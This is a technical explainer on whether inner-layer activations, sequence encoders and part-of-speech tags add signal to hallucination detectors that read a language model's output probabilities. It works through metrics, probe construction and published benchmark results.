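# Do inner-layer activations, autoregressive encoders and part-of-speech tags improve hallucination detectors?

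## What does a hallucination detector read, and what counts as added signal?

Language models sometimes write fluent text that is false or unsupported by the documents they were given, which researchers call a hallucination. A hallucination detector estimates how likely a piece of generated text is to contain one, usually as a score between 0 and 1. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), describes four ways a system can use such a score: to decline to answer, revise the answer, ask the user what they meant, or go back over its reasoning.

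Some hallucination detectors use sources outside the model that wrote the text, such as a search engine. Others need fewer resources because they use what that model, the generator, already computed while writing. The simplest of these use only its output scores. Researchers have tried to improve on them by adding vectors from inside the generator, models that process the tokens in order, and the grammatical category of each word. Whether any of these additions helps depends on what information the output scores already provide.

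### One token's path through the generator

Suppose the generator has received the prompt "The capital of France is" and must produce the next token (a word or a piece of one). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for the decoder-only transformer, the usual design of generative language models.

The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer then changes the stream in two moves. An attention block gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward network transforms each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the stream. Each adds its output to what is already there:

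$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Attention is causal, meaning that it never uses later positions. The vector $h^{(l)}$ in the stream after layer $l$ is an inner-layer activation, which many papers call a hidden state. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, so each token produces about 131,000 numbers that a detector could use.

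After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size (final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. If the vocabulary had three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "Berlin", the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The generator then samples a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

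Output-level signals all come from this last stage. They include the log-probability of the token that the generator chose and the entropy of the distribution, which is high when many tokens were plausible. Activations come from earlier in the model. The logit lens combines the two by applying the unembedding matrix to an inner layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that the resulting pseudo-logits are what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Liang and colleagues group them with token probabilities because they are predictions over the vocabulary. In a comparison with output logits, however, they belong with activations, because computing them requires access to the model's inner layers.

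A detector can collect the activations and logits after the text is written. Because no position depends on later ones, one pass over the finished text yields them at every position at once, a procedure called teacher forcing. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extracts its features this way. Teacher forcing also works on text that another model wrote, so a detector can use an observer model, a language model that only reads.

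### False, or merely unsupported

"Hallucination" is used for two different failures, which *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates by what a checker would compare the text with. Checking factuality requires an authoritative outside source about the world. *HalluLens* defines hallucination as a mismatch with something the model had access to, either its training data (extrinsic hallucination) or its input (intrinsic hallucination).

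Hallucination and factual error can each occur without the other. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 that is wrong, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. Another model receives a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars. When the user asks where they were held according to the document, it answers Paris, which is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model writes 1998, the correct year.

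Some papers define hallucination differently. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask models trivia and exam questions without attached documents and count every wrong answer as a hallucination. A detector in that setting has to find signs that the model lacks the knowledge. Detecting unsupported statements is a different task, and probably a harder one for output scores, because a model can depart from its source with high confidence where it has learned something else. A method that improves detection of one kind of error may therefore not improve detection of the other.

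Many studies of unsupported statements use the same labelled corpus, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 responses that six models wrote from supplied sources. The tasks were question answering, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. Annotators marked every hallucinated span by hand, including statements that might be true but that the source does not mention, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. According to *LUMINA* (2025), the corpus has 15,090 training and 2,700 test items, and later researchers added responses from Llama3-8B to the test set.

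### Token, span and response

In one RAGTruth item, the source gives weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, but the response recommends an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks". A token-level detector would score each token in the response and should give "20" and "32" high hallucination scores. A span-level detector has to identify where the faulty passage starts and ends. A response-level detector gives one verdict on the whole answer, even though most of it may be correct.

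People also find spans harder to label than whole responses. Two annotators working independently on RAGTruth agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Span labels are therefore noisier, and some of a detector's apparent span-level errors are disagreements about where a passage ends.

*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes five ways to get a verdict on a whole response from its tokens: pool the features of all tokens, for example by averaging; use only the first token; use only the last token; flag the response if any single token looks hallucinated; or flag it if any short window of tokens does. Under the any-token rule, a detector that performs very well on individual tokens can be useless on whole responses. If it raised a false alarm on 1% of correct tokens, and the alarms were independent, it would flag 63% of fully correct 100-token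 responses.

### How to score a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a random hallucinated item a higher score than a random correct one. For example, if two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the detector ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUROC needs no decision threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing features, but users still have to choose a threshold for flagging hallucinations. Papers often multiply AUROC by 100 and report it in points, where one point is 0.01.

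F1 does require a threshold. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are hallucinated, with recall, the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 10 answers contain hallucinations and a detector flags 8 answers, 6 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. That F1 may be only slightly better than the score from flagging every answer. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 43.1% of RAGTruth responses, and at that rate a program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.60. Because this baseline depends on the proportion of hallucinations, F1 values from test sets with different proportions are not comparable.

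The common measure for spans is intersection-over-union, which is the number of characters in both the predicted and the true span divided by the number in either. If annotators marked "1998" in the sentence "Google was founded in 1998" and the detector marked "in 1998", the overlap is 4 characters and the union is 7. The score is 0.57, although most readers would call the detection correct. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 shared task on finding hallucinated spans in 14 languages, uses this measure. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains that the true span in this task is the text that more than half of the annotators marked. When neither the annotators nor the detector mark anything, the ratio is zero over zero, and *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) sets it to 1.0 by convention. On a test set with many clean answers, this convention raises the score of a detector that marks nothing.

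### The three richer inputs

An inner-layer activation is a long list of numbers with no labels, so a detector needs a way to turn it into a score. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from answers they know to be right or wrong, without changing the language model. Bhatnagar and colleagues, for example, train a small network on the activations at one middle layer to output the probability that the answer is right.

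"Autoregressive encoder" has no settled meaning. "Autoregressive" normally describes a model that generates text token by token, and "encoder" usually suggests a model such as BERT, which represents each word from its context on both sides. Together, they can mean a sequence model that processes per-token features in order, so that it can respond to a sudden drop in probability or a run of uncertain tokens that an average would obscure. Bhatnagar and colleagues try a related idea by running a small transformer over the activations of all the tokens in a question, as an alternative to pooling them into one vector.

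"Autoregressive encoder" can also mean a full causal language model that reads the text. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned one, Llama-2-13B, to find hallucinated spans in RAGTruth, including spans that GPT-4 had written. A sequence model over the generator's own features can use only the information they contain, whereas a language model that reads the text has its own knowledge and often the source document. Its success may therefore have nothing to do with the order in which it reads.

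A part-of-speech tag is a word's grammatical category, such as noun, numeral or adposition. A separate program, called a tagger, assigns the tags without needing access to the generator. Taggers work on whole words while generators work on pieces of words, so Lu and colleagues give each piece the tag of its word. For example, if the tokeniser splits "modification" into "modi" and "fication", both are tagged as nouns. A detector can use tags as features or, as Lu and colleagues do, use them to group other features, for example by averaging a signal separately over nouns and numerals.

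| Feature | Where it comes from | Amount per token | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, entropy | Logits after the last layer | One number each | The generator's output probabilities |
| Inner-layer activation | Residual stream after a chosen layer | Thousands of numbers per layer | The generator's weights |
| Observer model's activation | Residual stream of a model that reads the text | Thousands of numbers per layer | The text and the observer's weights |
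| Part-of-speech tag | The finished text | One label | The text and a tagger |

### What counts as added signal

The obvious experiment is a contest: build one detector on logits and another on activations, and see which has the higher AUROC. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why this can mislead. They were studying what language models encode about grammar, and imagined a representation that holds only the parts of speech that a word's identity leaves open. It would lose a contest against plain word identity, because few words are ambiguous, yet it holds exactly what the plain input lacks. Their remedy is to train one classifier on the baseline $B$ together with the new representation $\phi$, and another on the baseline with a constant in place of $\phi$, and then to subtract:

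$$\text{added signal} = \text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

Here $B$ stands for the output-level signals, $\phi$ for the activations, the sequence encoding or the tags, and Perf for a score on held-out data. Suppose a logit detector reaches an AUROC of 0.80, an activation detector 0.75, and a detector with both inputs 0.86. Adding the activations improves the logit detector by 0.06, even though the activation detector is worse on its own.

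A detector's win over a baseline can also mislead, usually because the comparison is uneven. A probe is trained on thousands of labelled answers, while a score such as mean log-probability is trained on none, so part of the probe's lead may come from training. Comparing the scores of two classifiers of the same kind, trained on the same labels, removes that advantage. Improving a detector that already uses the logits is therefore better evidence of added signal than outperforming a separate logit-based detector, and each of the three inputs should be tested this way. Liang and colleagues use nested sets of features in their experiments, so each gain can be attributed to the features just added.

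The baseline must also include whatever is easy to predict from context. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score has no fixed meaning until one knows the floor, which is the score that a declared set of simple inputs already reaches. On RAGTruth the floor is high. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 68.6% of the business descriptions but in only about 30% of the other responses. A program that used only the task type, flagging every business description and nothing else, would have an AUROC of about 0.68 on the pooled corpus. Any rich feature that reveals the task type, as activations surely do and the mix of word classes may, can reach that score without detecting any hallucinations.

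## How far do the output logits go on their own?

A detector that reads only the generator's output has a probability for every vocabulary item at every position. For a 100-token response and a vocabulary of 100,000 items, that is ten million probabilities, which most baselines reduce to a single number.

### Five signals

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the generator gave to the token it actually wrote at position $i$, in a response of $n$ tokens. The mean log-probability is the average of the logarithms:

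$$\text{mean log-probability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

The mean log-probability is zero when the model assigned every token a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as the probabilities fall. Perplexity is $\exp(-\text{mean log-probability})$. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and a perplexity of 10 means that the uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Each measure can be calculated from the other, so both rank responses from most to least suspicious in the same order. The minimum probability is the smallest $p_i$ in the response.

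Entropy and the top-two gap also take into account tokens that the generator did not write. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary item $v$ at position $i$, the entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} P_i(v)\log P_i(v)$$

and the gap is the highest probability at that position minus the second highest. High entropy or a small gap suggests that the model was undecided.

Suppose a model writes "It opened in 1931" about a bridge, the year is wrong, and the four tokens had probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.15. The mean log-probability is −0.52 and the perplexity is 1.68. If the model had given the wrong year a probability of 0.92 instead, the perplexity would be 1.07, the same as for a correct year with that probability. The minimum probability wouldn't reveal the error either, because it would be 0.90 and belong to "opened", which is correct.

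Averages can also hide errors to which the model assigned a low probability. If the answer with the 0.15 token continued for another 40 tokens at 0.95 each, its perplexity would fall to 1.10. If the year also had a probability of 0.95, the perplexity would be 1.05. The minimum would still be 0.15 in the first case, which is why many papers report it next to the mean.

Entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities can rank the uncertainty of two predictions in opposite orders. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases in which the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. In the first, one other token has the remaining 0.5, and in the second, the remainder is spread over many tokens at 0.01 each. The second prediction has a higher entropy (2.65 against 0.69), which suggests it is much less certain, but it also has a larger gap (0.49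 against 0), which suggests it is more certain. A detector that uses only the chosen token's probability cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Confident errors

All five signals measure how strongly the generator expected certain tokens, not whether those tokens are true. The two are often correlated, because a generator that has not learned a fact tends to spread its probability over several guesses. But a generator that has learned something false, or something true that the supplied document contradicts, may make a confident error, which is a hallucination produced with as much confidence as a correct, supported answer.

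A better formula cannot remove this problem. If a right and a wrong answer come with identical probabilities, any detector that reads only those probabilities must give both the same score. The cost is easy to calculate. Let a share $c$ of the hallucinated answers be indistinguishable from correct ones, and suppose that the detector ranks all the others perfectly. It then wins every comparison that involves the distinguishable answers and, on average, half of those that involve the rest:

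$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = (1-c) + \frac{c}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

If 40% of hallucinations are confident errors of this kind, no detector based on the output can exceed 0.80.

Detectors also lose accuracy when the model is uncertain but correct. For example, many different words could begin a sentence, so entropy may be high at the first word even if the sentence is true.

### The first wrong token and the ones after it

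Token probabilities can rise partway through a single error. Suppose a model invents a restaurant called "Blue Lagoon". Before "Blue", there were many possible names, each with a low probability. After "Blue", the model may assign "Lagoon" a probability close to 1. A detector that uses only these probabilities could therefore flag "Blue" and miss "Lagoon", although both tokens are equally false.

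Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this effect on RAGTruth. They recomputed the logits for responses from four open models: Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2. These responses contain 6,857 hallucinated spans. They grouped the hallucinated tokens by position within a span and calculated how well individual signals separated each group from non-hallucinated tokens.

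For the first token of a hallucinated span, entropy and perplexity reached an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every signal tested was only slightly above 0.5. Entropy separated first tokens from later ones best. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so most hallucinated tokens are later tokens, which are almost impossible to detect with these signals. If the AUROC is 0.80 for one hallucinated token in seven and 0.52 for the other six, the AUROC for all of them together is 0.56.

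Even the result for later tokens may be slightly too high, because Snel and Oh reversed any signal whose average AUROC was below 0.5. For first tokens, some of the 0.8 may come from the start of a phrase and not from the error. A hallucinated span often starts with a new name, number or phrase, and models are less certain at such points in correct text too. Comparing hallucinated tokens with tokens from clean text may not remove this effect, because Snel and Oh grouped the clean tokens by position in the response. They also found that the signal for first tokens varied greatly between responses.

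One detectable token per hallucinated span may be enough to classify a whole response, provided the detector uses the highest token entropy and not the average. Marking a complete span is harder because the logits may show where it begins but give little indication of where it ends, at least when a detector looks at each token separately.

### A logits-only detector in 14 languages

Mu-SHROOM, a shared task in which organisers publish a dataset and score the predictions that teams send in, tested detectors on complete spans. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*) wrote questions about Wikipedia pages in 14 languages and collected answers from 38 open models. At least three annotators then marked the smallest stretches of each answer that would have to change to make it correct. Forty-three teams made 2,618 submissions.

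The organisers used intersection-over-union (IoU) and a rank correlation, which compares the hallucination probability a system gives each character with the share of annotators who marked that character. A system can therefore do well on correlation even if it chooses a poor threshold for the final spans.

The organisers supplied logits with every answer, but only for the tokens that the model had written. Without the other logits, a detector cannot calculate the probability of the chosen token, the entropy or the gap. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "Paris", "Lyon" and "Berlin" give "Paris" a probability of 0.67, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10.

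*Howard University* (Aryal and Akomoize, 2025) relies on the output logits alone. It computes six features for each token and names three of them: the raw logit, the token's relative position in the answer and the change in logit from the previous token. The features go to XGBOD, an outlier detector based on gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. One classifier covers all 14 languages. It was trained on the labelled validation answers, about 50 in each of ten languages.

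Hallucinated tokens were the minority in these data, so Aryal and Akomoize added artificial ones with SMOTE, which interpolates between real examples of the rarer class. They then chose the classifier's settings by cross-validation on the enlarged data. An artificial token can therefore end up in a different fold from the real tokens it was made from, so settings that let the classifier memorise examples may look better than they are.

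Aryal and Akomoize compare their system's test scores with a baseline's in ten languages. Their system had a higher IoU in all except German and Swedish, and a higher correlation in seven. Its IoU was 0.416 in French, against the baseline's 0.113, and 0.400 in Finnish, against 0.084. In English its IoU was higher but its correlation was lower, at 0.275 against 0.306.

These comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. Vázquez and colleagues list lower scores for the official neural baseline, a fine-tuned multilingual encoder that processes the answer without any fact-checking. The Howard system had a higher correlation in English than this baseline, which scored only 0.119. The organisers also scored a rule that marks every character as hallucinated, and it had a higher IoU than the Howard system in 12 of the 14 languages.

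| Language | Howard system, IoU | Mark everything, IoU | Howard system, correlation | Official neural baseline, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.416 | 0.454 | 0.399 | 0.021 |
| Finnish | 0.400 | 0.486 | 0.343 | 0.092 |
| Catalan | 0.273 | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.065 |
| English | 0.133 | 0.349 | 0.275 | 0.119 |
| Swedish | 0.111 | 0.537 | 0.067 | 0.097 |

Marking every character as hallucinated does well on IoU because the organisers selected answers that seemed to contain hallucinations, but its correlation is close to zero in every language. The Howard system had a positive correlation in all 14 languages and beat the official neural baseline in 12. The logits of the chosen tokens, together with their positions, therefore help to rank characters by how likely they are to be hallucinated, but the system was poor at turning that ranking into spans.

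It was also far behind the best entries, which reached an IoU of 0.65 in both English and French, and 0.79 in Italian. However, many teams looked up the facts, which gave them information that logits don't contain. Vázquez and colleagues found that a submission with document retrieval had about a 70% chance of achieving a higher IoU than one without it.

Aryal and Akomoize acknowledge that their classifier labels each token separately and does not explicitly model token order. The change from the previous logit is the only named feature that compares a token with a neighbour. If later tokens in a span look normal, as Snel and Oh found, a detector may need to use information from an uncertain token several positions earlier. Aryal and Akomoize propose sequence models as a next step.

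### Learning from whole distributions

The Howard system had one logit per token, while Bar-Shalom and colleagues' detector, LOS-Net, uses almost the whole distribution. At each position, it sorts the generator's next-token probabilities from highest to lowest and keeps the top 1,000. It also receives the probability and rank of the token the generator wrote. A small transformer with about a million parameters processes these numbers for all positions in the response and returns one score.

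Sorting the probabilities removes the information about which word each one belongs to. LOS-Net can detect that the generator had a strong second candidate, but not whether that candidate was a synonym or a different year. But sorting lets the same network process the output of generators with different vocabularies.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that LOS-Net can approximate a wide family of simpler scores, including the mean, minimum and maximum of the token probabilities. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

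They tested the network on three datasets: HotpotQA questions, which require several facts to answer and were given without the supporting documents; questions about the roles actors played in films; and IMDB reviews, which the generator had to classify as positive or negative. The detector had to predict whether the generator's answer was correct. An error on IMDB is a misclassified review, which few people would call a hallucination. The table gives AUROC in points for two of the three generators, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

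| Generator and dataset | Best simple score | Trained on chosen token and rank | LOS-Net | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 57.0 | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.0 |
| Mistral, Movies | 66.0 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3, HotpotQA | 67.0 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3, IMDB | 73.0 | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3, Movies | 75.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 |

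The best simple score is the highest result from six measures: the mean, minimum and maximum of the chosen tokens' logits and of their probabilities. LOS-Net beat that score in every case. It also beat the activation probe on IMDB with both generators and came within a point of the probe in three other cases. The probe was clearly better only on HotpotQA with Llama 3, where it led by 4.4 points.

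LOS-Net also outperformed semantic entropy, a far slower method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. An earlier version of *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral took an average of 1.93 seconds to write one response on a server with eight GPUs. Once the probabilities are available, LOS-Net takes about 0.00001 seconds per detection. Training it usually takes less than an hour on a single GPU.

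When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the network to detect hallucinations on one dataset or generator and applied it unchanged to another, it did not outperform the simple probability scores. It transferred better on a different task, recognising text that had been in a model's training data, where it often worked on generators it had not been trained on.

LOS-Net transferred much better after a little retraining. After ten passes over labelled data from the new setting, which took less than a minute, it beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 transfers between generators and 15 of 18 between datasets. It also beat a new network trained with only those ten passes in 16 of 18 cases of each kind. Earlier training therefore helps in a new setting, but only if labelled answers from that setting are available, and without them the mean log-probability may be just as good.

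### Were the earlier baselines too weak?

Unlike LOS-Net, simple logit scores ignore most of the distribution and are not trained. Bar-Shalom and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by training networks on the chosen token's probability and rank alone. The table above gives the result for the better of two such networks.

On IMDB, training added 34 points with Mistral and 16 with Llama 3, and using the rest of the distribution then added only 4 and 2 more. Training may help this much because a trained network can learn which token contains the verdict, while an average gives every token the same weight.

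The result was different on the two question-answering datasets, where the rest of the distribution added more than training did in three of the four cases. The clearest case is HotpotQA with Llama 3, where a detector trained on the chosen token alone did no better than the simple minimum logit, but the full input added 5.9 points. Across all six cases, the full input added between 1.5 and 5.9 points. These gains probably understate the value of the other candidates, because the chosen token's rank already contains some information about them.

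A detector does not need to keep many of those candidates. On HotpotQA with Mistral, the ten most probable tokens at each position held 99.5% of the probability on average. LOS-Net reached 71.8 points with only those ten and 72.9 with 1,000. So the simple scores lost useful information by discarding the other candidates, but most of it was in the first few alternatives. This matters for commercial models whose providers reveal only a short list of top tokens. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that the limit for OpenAI's GPT models was 20 when they wrote.

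Comparing activation probes only with the weak older baselines overstates how much activations help. On HotpotQA with Mistral, the activation probe is 10 points ahead of the best simple score but only 0.1 points ahead of LOS-Net. With Llama 3, its lead is also 10 points over the best simple score, but 4.4 over LOS-Net.

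## What can inner-layer activations hold that the logits do not?

LOS-Net performed worse than the activation probe on HotpotQA with Llama 3. Perhaps the activations contain information that never reaches the logits, or perhaps the information does reach them but LOS-Net loses it when it sorts the probabilities. Linear algebra narrows down the possibilities.

### From the last state to the logits

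Let $\tilde h$ be the residual stream at one position after the last layer and the final normalisation, a list of $d$ numbers. Let $W$ be the unembedding matrix, with $d$ rows and one column for each vocabulary item. The logits are

$$z = W^\top \tilde h$$

Each logit gives one linear equation in the $d$ unknown entries of $\tilde h$. With a stream of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 24 equations for every unknown. If 4,096 of them are independent (in mathematical terms, if $W^\top$ has full column rank), the logits determine the state exactly:

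$$\tilde h = (W W^\top)^{-1} W z$$

Suppose the state has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has three tokens, with columns (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Lyon" and (1, −2) for "Berlin". The logits are then 2, 1 and 0, and the first two are the same as the two numbers in the state.

The full set of probabilities is nearly as useful as the logits for recovering the state. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, but the differences between log-probabilities still equal the differences between logits. Here the log-probability of "Paris" is 1 above that of "Lyon" and 2 above that of "Berlin", so $h_1 - h_2 = 1$ and $2h_2 = 2$, and the solution is again (2, 1). A detector that has only the probability of "Paris", 0.67, cannot recover the state, because infinitely many states would produce that number.

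A linear probe on $\tilde h$ computes a weighted sum of its entries, and by the formula above, each entry is a weighted sum of logits. So every linear probe on the normalised last state has a counterpart on the full logit vector that gives the same scores. In practice the two may differ a little, because the design does not guarantee that $W$ has full rank, and some changes to the state may alter the logits so slightly that rounding hides them. Still, most of the information loss happens at steps other than the multiplication by $W$.

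### Where information can disappear

Normalisation removes the length of the vector. For example, the states (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they are identical after rescaling and produce the same logits. Some models also subtract the average of the entries, which removes one more number. At most two numbers out of 4,096 are lost, but a probe on the unnormalised state could benefit if length correlated with errors.

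Summarising the logits removes far more information. Even LOS-Net discards the names of the tokens, so nobody can tell which equation each value belongs to. Its near-tie with activation probes therefore does not test what the full logit vector contains.

Later layers can also overwrite information, because each layer adds to the residual stream. If a direction has the value 3 after layer 20 and layer 27 adds −3 to it, the final state has 0 in that direction, and no processing of the logits can recover the 3.

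The last state at a token can also contain information that the same token's layer-20 activation lacks, because attention in the later layers brings in information from earlier positions. Information can also remain in a form that a simple classifier cannot use. For example, a linear probe can detect that one entry is positive, but not that two entries have the same sign. A probe's score at a given layer therefore depends both on what information the activation contains and on how easily the probe can use it.

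### How a linear probe works

Building a linear probe takes five steps:

1. Choose a layer, and choose the tokens whose activations to use.
2. Pool them into one vector per response, for example by averaging.
3. Standardise each entry: subtract its mean over the training responses and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Fit a logistic regression to responses labelled right or wrong.
5. Score new responses with the fitted weights.

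Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a two-token answer has the activations (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and (4.0, 1.5, 3.0). Their average is (3.0, 1.0, 1.0). If the training means are (2.0, 0.8, 0.0) and the standard deviations are (2.0, 0.4, 1.0), the standardised vector is $x$ = (0.5, 0.5, 1.0). Logistic regression then computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

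With weights $w$ = (0.8, −1.2, 1.5) and $b$ = −0.4, the sum is 0.4 − 0.6 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.9, and the estimated probability of a hallucination is 0.71.

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for the wrong answers in the training data and low for the right ones. The fit usually includes a penalty on large weights. Without this penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights and 3,000 training answers can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, but would then perform badly on new answers.

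*EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) shows the size of this problem. It fitted penalised logistic regressions to activations from three models that answer questions about images. One of its two datasets, CRAG-MM, has 3,874 questions, and 80% of them were used for training. It compressed each activation with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. In the Llama model this reduced 4,096 numbers to 128. The best single layer then had an AUROC of 0.857 with Llama, 0.863 with Qwen and 0.818 with Pixtral, compared with 0.755, 0.775 and 0.721 without compression. A careless fit can therefore lower a probe's AUROC by about 0.1, so comparisons between probes and logits depend on how well the researchers fitted each.

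### The best layer is rarely the last

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a separate detector on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, using WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions. AUROC rose with small fluctuations to 0.877 near layer 20 of 28, then declined gradually. It peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and near layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B.

They attribute the decline to "the projection toward token space", which they say discards confidence signals that the model does not need for predicting the next token. This projection cannot be the multiplication by the unembedding matrix, because every point on their curve, including the last, uses activations from before that step. The curve fits the idea that the last few layers overwrite the signal, which Bhatnagar and colleagues also propose. It would fit equally well if the signal were still there but harder for a small network to extract.

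The curve also doesn't show that the logits lack the signal. Bhatnagar and colleagues compare their detector with semantic entropy and with HaloScope, another activation-based method, but not with any detector trained on logits. A direct test would be to train the same kind of classifier on a middle layer, on the normalised last state and on the full logit vector. Given the algebra, the last two classifiers should score about the same, and the gap between their scores and the middle-layer classifier's would measure the effect of the later layers.

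They also suggest that larger models have a wider gap between the information in their activations and the information in their output. Their detector's AUROC stayed level on WebQuestions and improved on MMLU-Pro, a set of professional exam questions, when they went from a 7-billion to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The detector therefore worked at least as well on the larger model, but without a logit detector at each size for comparison, these results don't show whether the gap widened.

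The best layer varies with the type of question, even within one model. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, trained classifiers on every layer of several models and chose the layer with the highest accuracy on separate validation data. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, that was layer 74 on questions from Google searches, 35 on school and university exam questions and 75 on medical questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was layers 23, 14 and 15 on the same three sets, in that order. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the validation sets had between 276 and 1,000 questions and neighbouring layers tend to score about the same. Choosing the layer on the test data therefore inflates the measured accuracy.

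### Which tokens carry the signal

Miyazato and colleagues describe SAPLMA, an early hallucination probe by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), as feeding the last token's activation at one chosen layer to a small neural network. The last token is a reasonable choice because attention can bring it information from the whole response, but it may come long after the words that determine whether the answer is correct. For example, a model asked "What is the capital of South Carolina?" might reply "It is Columbia", the only part that affects whether the answer is right, and continue with a clause about government, culture and education.

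According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared token positions and found the strongest signal at the exact answer tokens. A detector must find these tokens before it can use them. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to find them and judged it correct for 96.6% of exact answer tokens, but the detector then needs a second language model. Finding the answer should also help a detector that averages token probabilities.

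*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) avoids the second model by training the detector to choose the tokens itself. The system, HaMI, scores every token and averages the highest scores, which in a ten-token answer means the top two. Training raises this average for wrong answers and lowers it for right ones, so it needs labels only for whole responses. Another term in the training objective keeps the scores of neighbouring tokens similar.

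The tests of token choice used TriviaQA and SQuAD, two sets of factual questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Using the last token gave an AUROC 2.6 to 4.1 points higher than using the first, and HaMI's own selection added a further 0.7 to 3.0 points. The answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the last token was never far from the important words.

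The HaMI scores in this comparison come from the full system, which also multiplies the activations by semantic entropy. The fixed-token versions almost certainly do the same, because on TriviaQA with Llama even the last-token version (0.890) beats HaMI without semantic entropy (0.854). In three of the four cases, semantic entropy contributed more than the choice of tokens. Multiplying by each token's probability, which takes no extra compute, changed the score by at most 1.2 points.

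### Predicting an error before the answer

A detector can also use the question alone. Once the generator has processed the question's last token, a probe can use that token's activations, available from every layer, to estimate the risk of an error before the answer begins. A system could then send difficult questions to a stronger model without waiting for an answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that their detector uses less than 0.1% of the computation for one token.

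They trained it on four sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer was right. The table gives AUROC in points.

| Generator | Detector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Semantic entropy | 81.2 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 80.1 |
| | Activations, question only | 82.1 | 79.9 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| | Activations, question and answer | 89.0 | 83.8 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
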